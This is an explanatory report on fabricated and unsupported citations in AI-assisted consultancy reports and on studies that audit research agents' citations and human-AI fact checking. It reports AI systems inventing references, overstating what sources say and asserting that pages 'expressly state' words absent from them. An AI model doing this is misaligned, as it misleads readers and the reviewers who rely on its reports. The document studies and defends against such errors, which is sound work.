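Deloitte's accounts of its own review are hard to reconcile. In the letter, dated September 2, the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive wrote in an apology to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). In between, a second review under the firm's chief risk officer corrected the references and the court summary. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version also dropped invented quotations attributed to a federal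 judge. Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations but refunded over A$97,000 of the roughly A$440,000 contract, according to CFO Dive.

### PwC's four Middle East reports

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, a later article in the same series as the KPMG investigation, covers four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Only four references across these reports met GPTZero's definition of a false reference, but many others were flawed, and GPTZero found claims that their sources didn't support. The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026), which covered the findings on July 29, overstated them by describing the reports as "stuffed with fake footnotes". The oldest report dates from October 2024, so its errors had been public for about 21 months by then.

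One of the four false references cited an article on electric cars and air quality in Riyadh. It listed three authors, a journal, a volume, page numbers and a DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article). GPTZero found no trace of the article, and nothing in that volume of the journal matched it.

As it did with KPMG, the Financial Times verified the findings, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. PwC told the newspaper that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", The Decoder reports. The firm said it had quality controls but did not explain how the errors got past them, according to Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports*.

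### What is known about the use of AI

Only Deloitte has said that AI caused its false references. GPTZero infers that AI also caused KPMG's, because the references repeatedly paraphrase titles and name a source's subject as its author, mistakes a person would be unlikely to make so consistently. The inference is reasonable, but the AI Incident Database lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

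One web address in a PwC report contains the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com". Somebody probably copied the link from ChatGPT, though they may have written the sentence citing it themselves. GPTZero's detector estimated an 84 percent chance that AI wrote all of one PwC report. That estimate is based on the report's wording and doesn't show how PwC produced it.

False references don't always come with other signs of AI writing. GPTZero also found them in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and told Fortune that only around half of those papers seemed to be AI-generated or to have used AI heavily.

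In a more recent case, GPTZero flagged 31 references in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. Accenture reviewed one of the papers, on agriculture, and said it had found "human error" and "no evidence" that AI was responsible, but would not explain how it reached that conclusion. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the 31 studies have not been proven nonexistent, because GPTZero also flags real publications cited with incorrect details.

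A reviewer has to fix a bad reference whatever caused it. The cause matters mainly for deciding what else to check. A typing error may affect only one reference, but if an AI tool rewrote the whole list, every reference on it is suspect.

### How to check that a reference exists

To check the Carney reference, for example, the reviewer first searches for the exact title in quotation marks and finds nothing. Since people misquote titles, the reviewer then searches for the author and journal without the title. This finds Carney's real article, "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?" The author, year and journal match but the title doesn't, so the reference is garbled and the reviewer can correct it.

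Next the reviewer opens the article's own page. A search result may just be another document that copied the false reference, so the reviewer has to find the work itself or its entry in a publisher's or library's catalog. Opening the page can also reveal a worse problem, that the article doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Deloitte had cited Carney in support of modular system design, but according to the journalist's email, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

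If the second search also finds nothing, the reviewer can check the journal's table of contents, which shows whether the article appeared in the volume and on the pages given, and the DOI, which should open the article it belongs to. For a book, the reviewer can try the publisher's catalog and a large library's. Writing to the supposed author is slower, but it settled the matter for the two books attributed to Burton Crawford. When a reference is too vague to look up, as 12 of KPMG's were, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a link.

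Nobody appears to have published timings for this check. A reasonable guess is one minute for a reference that the first search finds and seven minutes for one that it doesn't. At that rate, a report with 30 different sources, two of them untraceable, would take 42 minutes to check, and forty such reports would take 28 hours. That is about a tenth of the 290 hours estimated earlier for checking every claim in forty reports.

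A random sample takes less time still. If $b$ of a report's $N$ references are bad, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-b}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

The table applies this to four of the consultancy reports, with a sample of five references. The EY Canada figures come from Raconteur, which reports that GPTZero found 16 nonexistent sources among the 27 citations in a 2025 report.

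| Report | References | Nonexistent or flagged as hallucinated | Chance that five random references include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada | 27 | 16 | 99% |
| KPMG, *Total Experience* | 45 | 16 | 90% |
| Accenture and IE University, on agriculture | 89 | 15 | 61% |
| PwC, *Transforming Governance* | 17 | 2 | 51% |

Anyone at EY or KPMG who had checked five references would almost certainly have found a problem, probably in under half an hour. Checking five references in PwC's report would have missed its two false ones about half the time. A sample with no errors is therefore good evidence that errors aren't widespread but weak evidence that there are none, so each reference behind a report's main conclusions still needs checking.

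### Why fluent text hides the error

The invented books attributed to Burton Crawford would have been very hard to catch by close reading. She is a real scholar who wrote *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, and Deloitte's false titles also began with "The Rule of Law". The footnotes gave a publisher and page numbers. The report cited one of the books the same way on five pages, so checking for consistency would not have exposed it. Experts can miss such errors too, as peer reviewers did with the false references in the NeurIPS papers.

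A reference list can contain a few clues that something is wrong. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but such products didn't go on sale until years later. One PwC report seems to cite the same study three times under different titles. Reviewers can use clues like these to decide which references to look up first, but the Riyadh article had none that a nonspecialist would notice.

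### What the check cannot show

A search can miss a real source, because web pages move and some documents are private or exist only in print. GPTZero states that its software catches 99 of every 100 flawed references, but the software flags anything it can't find online, so it also flags some real sources. A flag from such a tool is a reason to look for the source by hand.

Finding a reference shows even less about the claim it is cited for. Most references in an AI research report will probably turn up in a search, since AI assistants with web search seldom invent sources. KPMG's reference for its claims about UBS was one of the five that GPTZero found to exist. A reviewer searching for the title would have found the article at once, but it did not describe the AI agents that KPMG credited to the bank.

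## An audit of citations written by 14 AI models

A technology team at PwC in the United States audited the citations of 14 AI models to measure how often the models cite real pages that don't support the claim, as KPMG did with UBS (Onweller et al., *Cited but Not Verified*, May 2026). Over 80 percent of the leading models' citations led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent, depending on the model, passed a check on whether the page supported the claim.

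### From a finished report to three scores

Eleven of the models were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three were open models that anyone can download. Each worked as a research agent with web search. The researchers gave the agents 130 questions from two existing tests and told them how to format their citations.

A program that used no AI split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with the pages it cited. Models often put a single link at the end of a passage, so the program also paired that link with the uncited sentences before it. The researchers then fetched the cited pages and ran three yes-or-no checks on every pair.

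The link check failed any page that was missing, blocked or too slow to load. For the topic check, an AI judge compared the sentence with up to 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether they covered the same subject. For the support check, an AI judge looked in the page for the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The citation failed if the page contradicted them, if it didn't contain them, or if the judge was uncertain.

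Suppose the housing report had cited the right pilot evaluation but reported the 12 percent saving as 21 percent. The citation would pass the link and topic checks, and only the support check could catch the mistake.

### What a working link and the right topic are worth

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim | Support among on-topic pages, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 80% |
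| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 65% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 55% |
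| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 45% |

The last column is a calculation from the published figures. It shows how much a reviewer learns from seeing that a page is on topic. Citations that are both on topic and supported can't outnumber the supported ones, so

$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{on topic}) \le \frac{P(\text{supported})}{P(\text{on topic})}$$

Before a reviewer opens the link, a GPT-5.4 citation has a 48 percent chance of passing the support check. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, so a working link does not change that estimate. A page on the right topic raises it to 51 percent at most. For the other models, an on-topic page raises the chance by 3 to 12 percentage points.

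Newer models didn't always do better either. On the support check, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. The three open models, already old by then, produced a usable cited report for only 17 to 40 percent of the questions, and 24 to 51 percent of their citations passed the support check.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They tested seven limits on the number of tool calls (searches or page openings), ranging from 2 to 150. The table gives the share of citations that passed the support check.

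| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every level, the share of links that worked and the share of pages that were on topic were both above 92 percent. The paper's summary gives the average fall in support as 42 percent, but this figure is in percentage points, the average of falls of 62 and 22 points. In relative terms, GPT-5.4's support rate fell by nearly four fifths and Claude's by a little over a quarter.

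The researchers blame information overload, meaning that a model with more sources to combine is more likely to mix them up. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study traced errors through three open-source research systems that each divide work among several AI agents. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of the sentences sampled. In one system, the agent that summarized all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62 percent. Most of the errors in that system's final reports arose in the main agent, which assembles the text. About 31 percent of the main agent's errors were statements that its material didn't support. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, so the statement itself could still have been sound.

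The paper gives no sample sizes for the depth test, though. GPT-5.4's percentages could come from as few as 14 citations at the lowest limit and 120 at the highest. Even with samples that small, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain its 62-point fall. Claude's 22-point fall is less certain, because its percentages at the lowest limit could come from as few as five citations. GPT-5.4 also did better in the main audit, with 48 percent, even though the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls there, so the choice of questions probably matters too.

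Studies that measured the quality of answers instead of citations found little connection between that quality and the amount of searching. Across the 1,600 search runs in *LongSearchEval* (2026), no measure of search activity correlated above 0.14 with the outcome scores. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) describes one question on which AI agents made between 19 and 174 tool calls. The five agents that got full marks made between 37 and 45. The agent with 174 calls met every criterion for the content of the answer but cited no legal authority.

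The number of searches is also a poor guide to how much an agent has read. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports each from GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Luna had opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 had opened 2 percent. Luna wrote mostly from the extracts in its search results, which were typically 585 characters long. An extract that short can show what a page is about but omit the sentence that limits its finding. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that a small model's citations were better supported when it saw more of each paper, partly because it then saw more than the abstract.

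So a long search is no reason to trust a report's citations. Searching longer may well make the citations worse, but one experiment on two models is weak evidence for a general rule.

### What the audit counts as a failure

Onweller and colleagues don't report how many citations failed because the page contradicted the claim and how many failed because the judge found no evidence or couldn't decide. The judge did not confirm the 52 percent of GPT-5.4's citations that failed, but some of the claims may still be true.

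The 5,000-character limit, about 800 words, could matter a great deal. The pilot's 12 percent figure, for example, is on page 31, well past that point. The paper states the limit only for the topic check and describes the support check as using the retrieved source, but its outline of the program passes the same page text to both checks. It is therefore unclear whether the support check received whole pages. If it didn't, it would have failed every sound citation whose evidence came after the cutoff. Truncation alone can't easily explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, though, unless GPT-5 Mini cited material from much further down the page.

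The audit scored each cited page separately against the whole sentence, which probably inflated the number of failures as well. Suppose the housing report included the sentence "Thermostats cut gas use by 12 percent, and most tenants liked them," and cited the pilot evaluation and a tenant survey. Each document supports half of the sentence, so both citations could fail even though together they support all of it. An agent that finds more sources can attach more of them to one sentence, which might account for part of the depth effect.

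The judge's own errors matter too. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people afterward. Suppose the judge passes a share $r$ of the citations that are truly supported and a share $f$ of those that aren't. If the true support rate is $T$, the measured rate $M$ will be

$$M = rT + f(1-T), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{M-f}{r-f}$$

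For GPT-5.4, $M$ is 0.477. If the judge has $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the true rate is 47 percent. If the judge is much stricter, with $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$, the true rate is 78 percent.

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations marked unsupported ranged from about 3 to 18 percent, mostly because the stricter checkers rejected sound citations. One checker, GPT-4o, recognized only 46 percent of the supported claims in a human-labeled set of scientific claims. Rates from different audits therefore can't be compared directly, and small differences between them are not meaningful.

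### Two audits of earlier systems

The broad pattern doesn't depend on the PwC team's method. In *DeepTRACE* (2026), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research products in August 2025. They left out the roughly 15 percent of pages they couldn't read and used the full text of the rest, so neither blocked pages nor truncation can explain their results.

They also tested every statement against every source that the report listed, including sources that the statement did not cite. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $F_{ij}$ be 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Citation accuracy is the share of citations that support their statement:

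$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

In the audit's worked example, four of a report's seven citations are accurate, or 57 percent. The report's sources also support statements in six places where it doesn't cite them. So if a cited source doesn't support a statement, a reviewer may find support in another of the report's sources.

Citation accuracy for the deep research products ranged from about 40 to 80 percent. GPT-5's deep research mode was highest at 79 percent, followed by You.com's at 72, Copilot's at 62 and Perplexity's at 58. Gemini's figure is 50 percent in the paper's table but 40 percent in its text. An AI judge again decided what counted as support, and its judgments correlated moderately with people's (0.62) on 100 test cases.

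The paper also reports that 97.5 percent of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support from any listed source, which is harder to accept. The average Perplexity report had about six citations, and if 58 percent of them were accurate, three or four statements per report must have had support. Both figures can be right only if the researchers had classed nearly all of those supported statements as irrelevant to the question.

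In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to score each pair of a claim and a source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The average score is therefore the share of pairs with full support minus the share with none. Readers can work out all three shares from the published averages.

| System | Full support | Partial support | No support |
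|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Gemini ranks last if only full support counts, but first, with 91 percent, if partial support also counts. A yes-or-no audit doesn't show whether partial support was counted. A reviewer can usually fix a partly supported claim by rewriting the sentence, but must find another source for an unsupported claim or delete it.

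### Newer models still overstate their sources

Models have improved a great deal since these audits, but studies from the autumn of 2026 still find claims that are stronger than the cited page supports. Singha Roy and colleagues examined the main conclusions of reports from seven systems, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini Deep Research. For each conclusion, one AI agent gathered evidence from all of the report's cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored how far the conclusion overstated the combined evidence. On every set of questions, at least 22 percent of each system's conclusions were materially too strong, and for Gemini the share was 85 to 93 percent.

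Those shares may be somewhat high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's adverse verdicts. The conclusions often had real support in one of the cited documents, so a reviewer who traced a single link might approve them. In one report, a system concluded that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on uneven data from different institutions. The cited work showed that the method reduces the problem but that performance still gets worse as the data become more uneven.

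Giving the agents the full documents and instructions to match their wording to the evidence cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either one alone had a much smaller effect. Within any one system, reports that cited more documents were no more prone to overstatement, which is another reason for caution about the depth result.

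The most recent models make a similar mistake when they describe earlier research. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which Zyskind kept out of the search results. In 43 cases, a system described a cited paper as answering the question completely or in all but one important respect. An independent check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When the systems compared each paper with the question as a separate task, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions they had written.

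That is a narrow type of claim, and 43 cases are few. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares current products more broadly, giving each an evidence score out of 100 for the quality of its sources and how well they support the report. The scores range from 40 for Qwen Deep Research to 86 for ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6. They aren't percentages of supported citations, and the AI evaluator matched people's preferences on evidence in only 59 percent of the comparisons, its lowest agreement on any aspect of the reports. The gap between the best and worst products is probably real, but readers can't use the scores to decide which citations to doubt, even in a report from the best product.

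### Why the reviewer has to find the passage

A dead link or an irrelevant page is still good evidence of a bad citation, but few bad citations from leading models now have either fault. Checking the cited work's title doesn't help much. *SurveyGraph* (2026) compared 160 cited sentences from AI-written surveys with the title of the cited paper and the title of a similar paper that the sentence didn't cite. The cited paper's title was the closer match in only 72 cases, slightly fewer than the 80 expected by chance.

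An exact quotation may not fully support the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer medical questions from four clinical guidelines and attach a quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached an accurate quotation to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 percent. One answer advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. Searching the same guideline sections for the missing details raised the share of supported claims to 85 percent. A reviewer who finds that a quotation leaves out part of a claim should therefore read the text around the quotation before rejecting the claim.

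An AI system's assurance that a source supports a claim also needs checking. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers replaced the correct page of a legal citation with a wrong one and asked GPT-5 whether the page supported the claim. In about two thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed the swap, it said that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" words that weren't on it. Searching the page for those words would have exposed the error.

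Source tracing therefore has to end at a particular passage, and the reviewer has to compare each part of the claim with it. In the housing example, the reviewer found the 12 percent figure on page 31 and approved the sentence. But the passage supports only a fall in gas use in the participating homes over one winter. It doesn't support the sentence's claims that the thermostats caused the fall and that the result applies to households in general. The reviewer could have narrowed the sentence at that point, before finding the later trial.

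## Specialists checking AI reports, alone and with an AI checker

Comparing each part of a claim with its source takes judgment. Huang and colleagues tested how well specialists do this with claims from AI research reports on the specialists' own subjects. They mixed in some claims whose answers they already knew. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8 percent of these known-answer claims right. After three more rounds, in which an AI checker disputed their verdicts, they got 90.9 percent right.

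### The specialists and the hidden claims

The specialists were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had at least one peer-reviewed first-author paper in the area they would be checking. Huang and colleagues wanted current students because the more senior researchers in their pilot often knew the field broadly but missed fine details. People in the pilot who studied one branch of language model research were also slower and made more mistakes on a report about a neighboring branch.

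Each specialist wrote six research questions. Three AI systems (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) each produced two reports, and the specialist picked the one from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test included 15 reports, which implies five specialists. They judged about 40 claims from each report. They earned an average of $30 an hour and knew that full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

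That test consisted of 143 of the 621 claims. The researchers had made 120 of these false by altering real sentences. For example, one report on farm soil put antibiotic resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the researchers changed this to one per 300. The other 23 claims were true, had a citation and made a narrow point, such as a single statistic. Afterward the researchers showed the specialists the known-answer claims and how they had made them. The specialists agreed with all but one of the answers, so they could recognize the errors once someone pointed them out.

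### Why 60.8 percent is worse than it sounds

The specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8 percent. Someone who marked every claim unsupported without reading any would have got 120 right, or 84 percent, but would also have rejected every true claim. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were planted errors that they had approved.

The same arithmetic puts limits on their detection rate $D$. If they got all the true claims right, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, and if they got none of them right, they caught 87:

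$$\frac{87-23}{120} \le D \le \frac{87}{120}$$

So the specialists caught between 53 and 73 percent of the errors. The lower end is more likely, since the true claims were easy to confirm. That is still much better than the BMJ's reviewers, who found 25 to 33 percent, but those reviewers had to find the errors in a whole paper, while the specialists were given specific sentences to judge.

On ordinary claims the same people would have looked far more reliable. Suppose they recognized 90 percent of true claims, which would mean they caught 55 percent of the errors. Leaving aside the altered sentences, 27 percent of the test claims were unsupported. With that mix, the specialists would be right about 81 percent of the time and would still approve almost half of the errors. (The 27 percent is probably higher than for the reports as a whole, because the researchers favored important claims and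 those that an AI system had doubted.)

The specialists reported high confidence. Fatigue may have contributed to their mistakes, since people in the pilot stayed focused for the first several claims and then got worse. Adding a second specialist did not help much in the pilot either. The second specialist tended to defer to the first unless they knew exactly the same subject.

Experts also disagree when the task is easier. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two experts compared single facts from AI-written conclusions with the full medical review on the same question. They spent about six minutes on each fact, but their verdicts matched only 69 percent of the time. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts checked claims from AI answers about the news. Their agreement score was 0.39, about as low as the 0.42 of Aslett's fact checkers.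 Most of those disagreements were about how strictly to read a sentence. For example, the experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence covered enough countries to support the claim that "most states" openly see a legitimacy problem in the UN Security Council. Differences like that can't explain much of the DeepFact result, because its specialists accepted the answers when they saw them.

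### How a dispute works

In each later round, an AI checker judged the same claims and wrote down its evidence and reasoning. If its verdict matched the current one, that verdict stood. If it didn't, the specialist compared the two arguments and accepted the checker's verdict, rejected it or revised it. The outcome became the current verdict, and a stronger checker challenged it in the next round. The specialists did not know how good each checker was. They were told only that both the checker's verdicts and their own contained mistakes.

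| Round | AI checker | Known-answer claims right | Claims needing the specialist | Share of specialists' time | Time per claim, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% | 100% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% | 55% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% | 30% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% | 30% |

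The last column is calculated from the two before it. Settling a dispute took roughly half as long as checking a claim from scratch, and less than a third as long by the second round. The three rounds together took about a third of the total time.

The whole project took over 400 hours, including the researchers' own work on five computer science reports. If all 400 hours had gone into the test claims, the first check would have averaged 25 minutes per claim, and each round 1 dispute would have averaged 14 minutes. The specialists probably took less time than that, but it may still have been well above the five minutes per claim assumed earlier for an average Gemini report. At 25 minutes each, checking that report's 87 statements would take 36 hours.

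Specialists still benefit when they can't settle every dispute. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the specialists had settled only a random half of the disputes in each round, and accuracy still reached 85.3 percent by the end. With three quarters settled, it reached 89.5 percent.

### When the checker helped and when it misled

For the first of these rounds, Huang and colleagues published what happened to each known-answer claim. The counts below follow from their percentages.

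| Specialist alone | Checker | After the specialist decided | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Corrected | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Still wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Resisted the bad advice | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Misled | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Still right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Still wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The specialists and the checker disagreed on 63 claims, and the specialists settled 51 of those correctly. Together they got 115 claims right, compared with 87 for the specialists alone and 104 for the checker alone. So the specialists improved on the checker's verdicts rather than just copying them.

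The specialists never corrected a claim that both they and the AI checker had got wrong, partly because the method had them decide only the claims on which the two disagreed. Of the 80 claims on which specialist and checker agreed, 16 (20%) were wrong. The rate would be lower in an ordinary report, because most of the known-answer claims were false, but agreement between a specialist and an AI checker doesn't prove that a claim is right.

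A stronger checker can reopen some of these claims. Round 1 left 16 shared mistakes and 12 others among the known-answer claims, and only 13 were still wrong after round 3. Even if the later rounds fixed all 12 of the others, they must also have fixed at least three of the shared mistakes.

### Whether the AI made the difference

*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science article by members of the research team, attributes the improvement to the change of task. A specialist settling a dispute only has to compare two arguments, instead of finding the evidence, interpreting it and reaching a verdict from scratch.

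That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The specialists saw the same claims in every round. By the end they knew the reports and much of the literature, and had spent 50% more time on the task. Huang and colleagues report no group that rechecked its verdicts without AI, so nobody knows how many errors a second look alone would have caught.

The round 1 results suggest that a second look was not the main cause. Specialists corrected 32 of the 40 mistakes that the checker disputed and none of the 16 that it agreed with. But they had little reason to reopen a claim that nobody disputed, and a note simply asking them to look again at the 40 disputed claims might have worked nearly as well as the checker's evidence. A fair test would give one group the disputes with evidence, another only a list of the disputed claims, and a third a list of randomly chosen claims of the same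 length.

A side experiment supports part of Amazon's explanation. When Huang and colleagues had AI agents settle disputes with one another, the results were more accurate than either agent's own verdicts. A weaker agent judging a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. They conclude that the available evidence limits accuracy more than skill in judging does. If this also holds for people, an AI checker is useful mainly for the documents it finds. Some of an AI checker's objections are also useful after experts have approved a claim. In *NewsBench*, senior fact checkers rechecked more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60 percent of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, although some remained.

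*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, included people who worked without AI. Online workers checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers and were right 75.1 percent of the time, while an AI checker was right 87.7 percent of the time. The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest. On these, the workers' majority answer was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the checker. Using the workers' answers for those sentences raised accuracy across the full set to 89.3 percent. Showing the workers the evidence the checker had found raised it to 91.3 percent.

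People can check claims better with evidence from an AI checker than alone. But that benefit disappeared as the workers improved with practice, and more persuasive kinds of help began to do harm. DeepFact's specialists also got plenty of practice, on the same claims used to measure their improvement.

Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged questions on subjects from factual accuracy to unsafe behavior by AI agents, some with AI help and some without. The researchers took the most common answer from each group of three. On questions that the AI model got wrong, the groups were right 36.7 percent of the time without help and 20.6 percent with one kind of help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better where the model was right. The researchers did not treat the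 comparison as proof of cause and effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that AI help raised accuracy mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, not because they overrode wrong ones.

The specialists in DeepFact showed a milder form of the same pattern. On the 39 known-answer claims that the first checker got wrong, they were right on 23 before they saw its verdict and on 19 afterward, a fall from 59 to 49 percent. The effect may have been smaller because they knew the subject. They also gave their own verdict before seeing the checker's, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. An organization can easily have its reviewers do the same by hiding the checker's verdict until they have entered their own.

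### How DeepFact-Eval searches

Older automatic checkers mostly split a sentence into small facts, search for each one, and judge it from the short extracts on the results page. This works for a fact like a birth date, but a single passage rarely states a research report's claim outright, and the evidence may be spread over a whole paper.

DeepFact-Eval first reads the whole report to establish what a sentence refers to. It then writes up to five search queries meant to cover the relevant literature, runs them on Google and has a cheaper AI model summarize the documents. Because summaries leave things out, it next writes questions for each document about the details the claim depends on. If the answers aren't enough for a verdict, it can search once more. It keeps at most 40 sources and finishes with a verdict and its reasons.

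For the thermostat sentence in the housing report, the AI checker might search for trials of smart thermostats and find both the pilot and the later trial. Their summaries would probably give savings of 12 and 3 percent. Asking how each study measured the saving should then reveal that only the later one had a comparison group. Tracing the report's sources would not have led to the later trial, because the report doesn't cite it.

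### What the checker gets right, and what it costs

On the full set of 621 test claims, DeepFact-Eval matched the final verdicts 83.4 percent of the time. FIRE, the best of the older pipelines, matched them 58.5 percent of the time. About 60 percent of the claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have scored slightly higher than FIRE.

A reviewer needs to know how often a checker approves a bad claim, and accuracy doesn't show that. It can be worked out from the published scores. Let $s$ be the share of claims that are supported, $R$ the share of supported claims that the checker approves, and $P$ the share of its approvals that are correct. Then

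$$\text{share of unsupported claims caught} = 1 - \frac{sR}{1-s}\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

The scores of most checkers imply that $s$ is about 0.61, which gives the third column of figures below. All the checkers except the one in the last row used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims caught, about | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | negligible |
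| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% | negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 23% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 77% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, claims in groups of 5 | 77.9% | 88% | 62% | $0.30 |
| DeepFact-Eval, claims in groups of 10 | 76.3% | 89% | 57% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 80% | not reported |

SAFE catches as many bad claims as the best checker, but only because it also rejects most of the good ones. GPT Researcher, a general research agent, approves nearly everything. Paying for a deeper search with it, at $0.28 per claim, made no difference, and that search scored 68.3 percent.

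Grouping means checking related claims together so that they share the same searches. In groups of ten, the checker misses about 43 of every 100 unsupported claims, up from 23 when it checks claims one at a time. It approves supported claims as readily as before, so the loss of accuracy, which Huang and colleagues describe as minor, comes entirely from missed errors. Grouping therefore suits a first pass over a report better than it suits checking the claims behind the report's conclusions.

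Checking the 87 statements in an average Gemini report would cost about $101 one at a time, $26 in groups of five and $18 in groups of ten, at OpenAI's December 2025 prices. Even the cheapest option costs several times the $2.50 or so that one user paid to have a report written. If nine of the 87 statements were wrong, DeepFact-Eval, checking them one at a time, would catch about seven and miss two, and it would also flag about nine correct statements. A specialist would then have about 16 flagged statements to check instead of all 87.

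Some of the errors the AI checker misses are small. One report described several sets of test questions as requiring more than one step of reasoning. The checker approved the sentence after confirming that the system in question had used those sets. A human reviewer rejected it because most questions in one of the sets take a single step.

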